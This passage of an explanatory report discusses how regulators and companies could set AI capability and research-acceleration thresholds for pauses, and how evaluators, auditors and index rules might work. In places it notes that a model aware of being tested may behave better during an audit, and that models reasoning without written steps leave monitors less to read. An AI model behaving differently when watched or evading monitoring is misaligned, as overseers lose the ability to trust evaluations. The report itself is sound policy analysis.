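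This evidence is weak because it covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may simply have behaved better during the audit. Stronger pretraining also has a safety drawback. OpenAI found that as loss fell, its models could do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

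Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, although they prefer other ways of slowing down. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the rules. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could catch up quickly if the limit ended or a rival stole the methods. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that surpasses the best human researchers. In that case, a loss limit would come too late to prevent it.

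Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Acceleration thresholds in company policies

Some companies' safety policies already include the speed of research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of AI self-improvement. One sign of this level is that, for several months, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

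*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold comes too late and that the framework doesn't define its terms. For example, "several months" could mean three months or seven. At five times the old speed, that would be 15 months' worth of progress or almost three years' worth. The framework also has no rule for deciding when two improvements are equivalent. Such a rule would require a scale with equal steps.

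According to the same critique, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, close enough to 2 that the choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold is met. A policy therefore has to specify the baseline period and the version of the index.

The companies also decide themselves whether they have crossed these thresholds. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only risk category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had tested. The critique calls for an independent body to order a halt when METR's 50% time horizon exceeds two months. This would take the decision away from the company. But two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly 20 times the 16 hours above which METR considered its older tests unreliable. METR's longer tasks would have to give reliable results at that length before anyone could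 enforce the rule.

Outside review can find errors that a company misses. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed the report and found that its evidence did not support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and whose questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 15 people in a random sample answer "no", as many as 18% of the staff they represent could still disagree.

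METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation. A company can reach the right conclusion about one model using a method that would miss the risk from the next.

### Safeguards and their costs

Secret test questions protect against contamination and make tuning harder. But it takes many of them to show whether a model has an unfair advantage on the public ones. If a model scores 80% on a large public test and 70% on 50 secret questions, the 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 500 secret questions the standard error falls to 2 points, but experts have to write ten times as many questions. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes.

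Using several measures makes the result harder to manipulate, but the rule for combining them affects both how much harder and how often false alarms occur. Suppose a pause begins when any one of four measures crosses its limit, and each has a 5% chance of doing so by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. If a pause requires all four, false alarms almost disappear, but a company can avoid the pause by holding down whichever measure is easiest to manipulate. A regulator could let any one measure trigger an investigation and require stronger evidence for a pause.

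Outside measurement works only if the evaluators have enough access. To check a loss figure, Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. That takes time and skilled staff, and it gives more people access to valuable secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting independent evaluators who can test unreleased models. Access to unreleased models matters because Anthropic's best internal model in November had an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for its best released one.

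In the Chinese tax study, Chen and colleagues found that a sharp threshold can work better than a gradual tax credit when relabelling is common, because officials can concentrate on the companies that claim to have crossed it. This suggests that AI regulators, who would be enforcing a limit, should look just below it. The tax researchers could look for statistical patterns across thousands of companies, but only a few developers train frontier models, so regulators would have to examine each case closely.

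If the World Bank had published its rules for revisions in advance, it could not have searched for a better formula after the ranks were known. Limits on AI need such rules too. If a regulator had set a limit of 170 on the AECI, Claude Mythos 5.1 would have crossed it when its published score rose from 161.98 to 172.5, even though the model had not changed. A regulator could freeze one version of the index, or define the limit as a distance from the scores of named older models and rescore all the models together. But companies can plan around fixed rules, and regulators may need months to correct a fault in them.

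The people who produce a score should also not depend on those who receive it. The World Bank ranked its own member countries and sold some of them advice, including on the conditions the ranking measured. AI testing has similar ties. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of its questions and answers. Epoch AI disclosed this fully only after OpenAI had announced a record score. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the questions, and Epoch AI set aside 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of the score should have known about its funding and access from the start. A fund that all developers pay into could hire evaluators without letting any one company choose them. The evaluators would still need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, unless a law required access.
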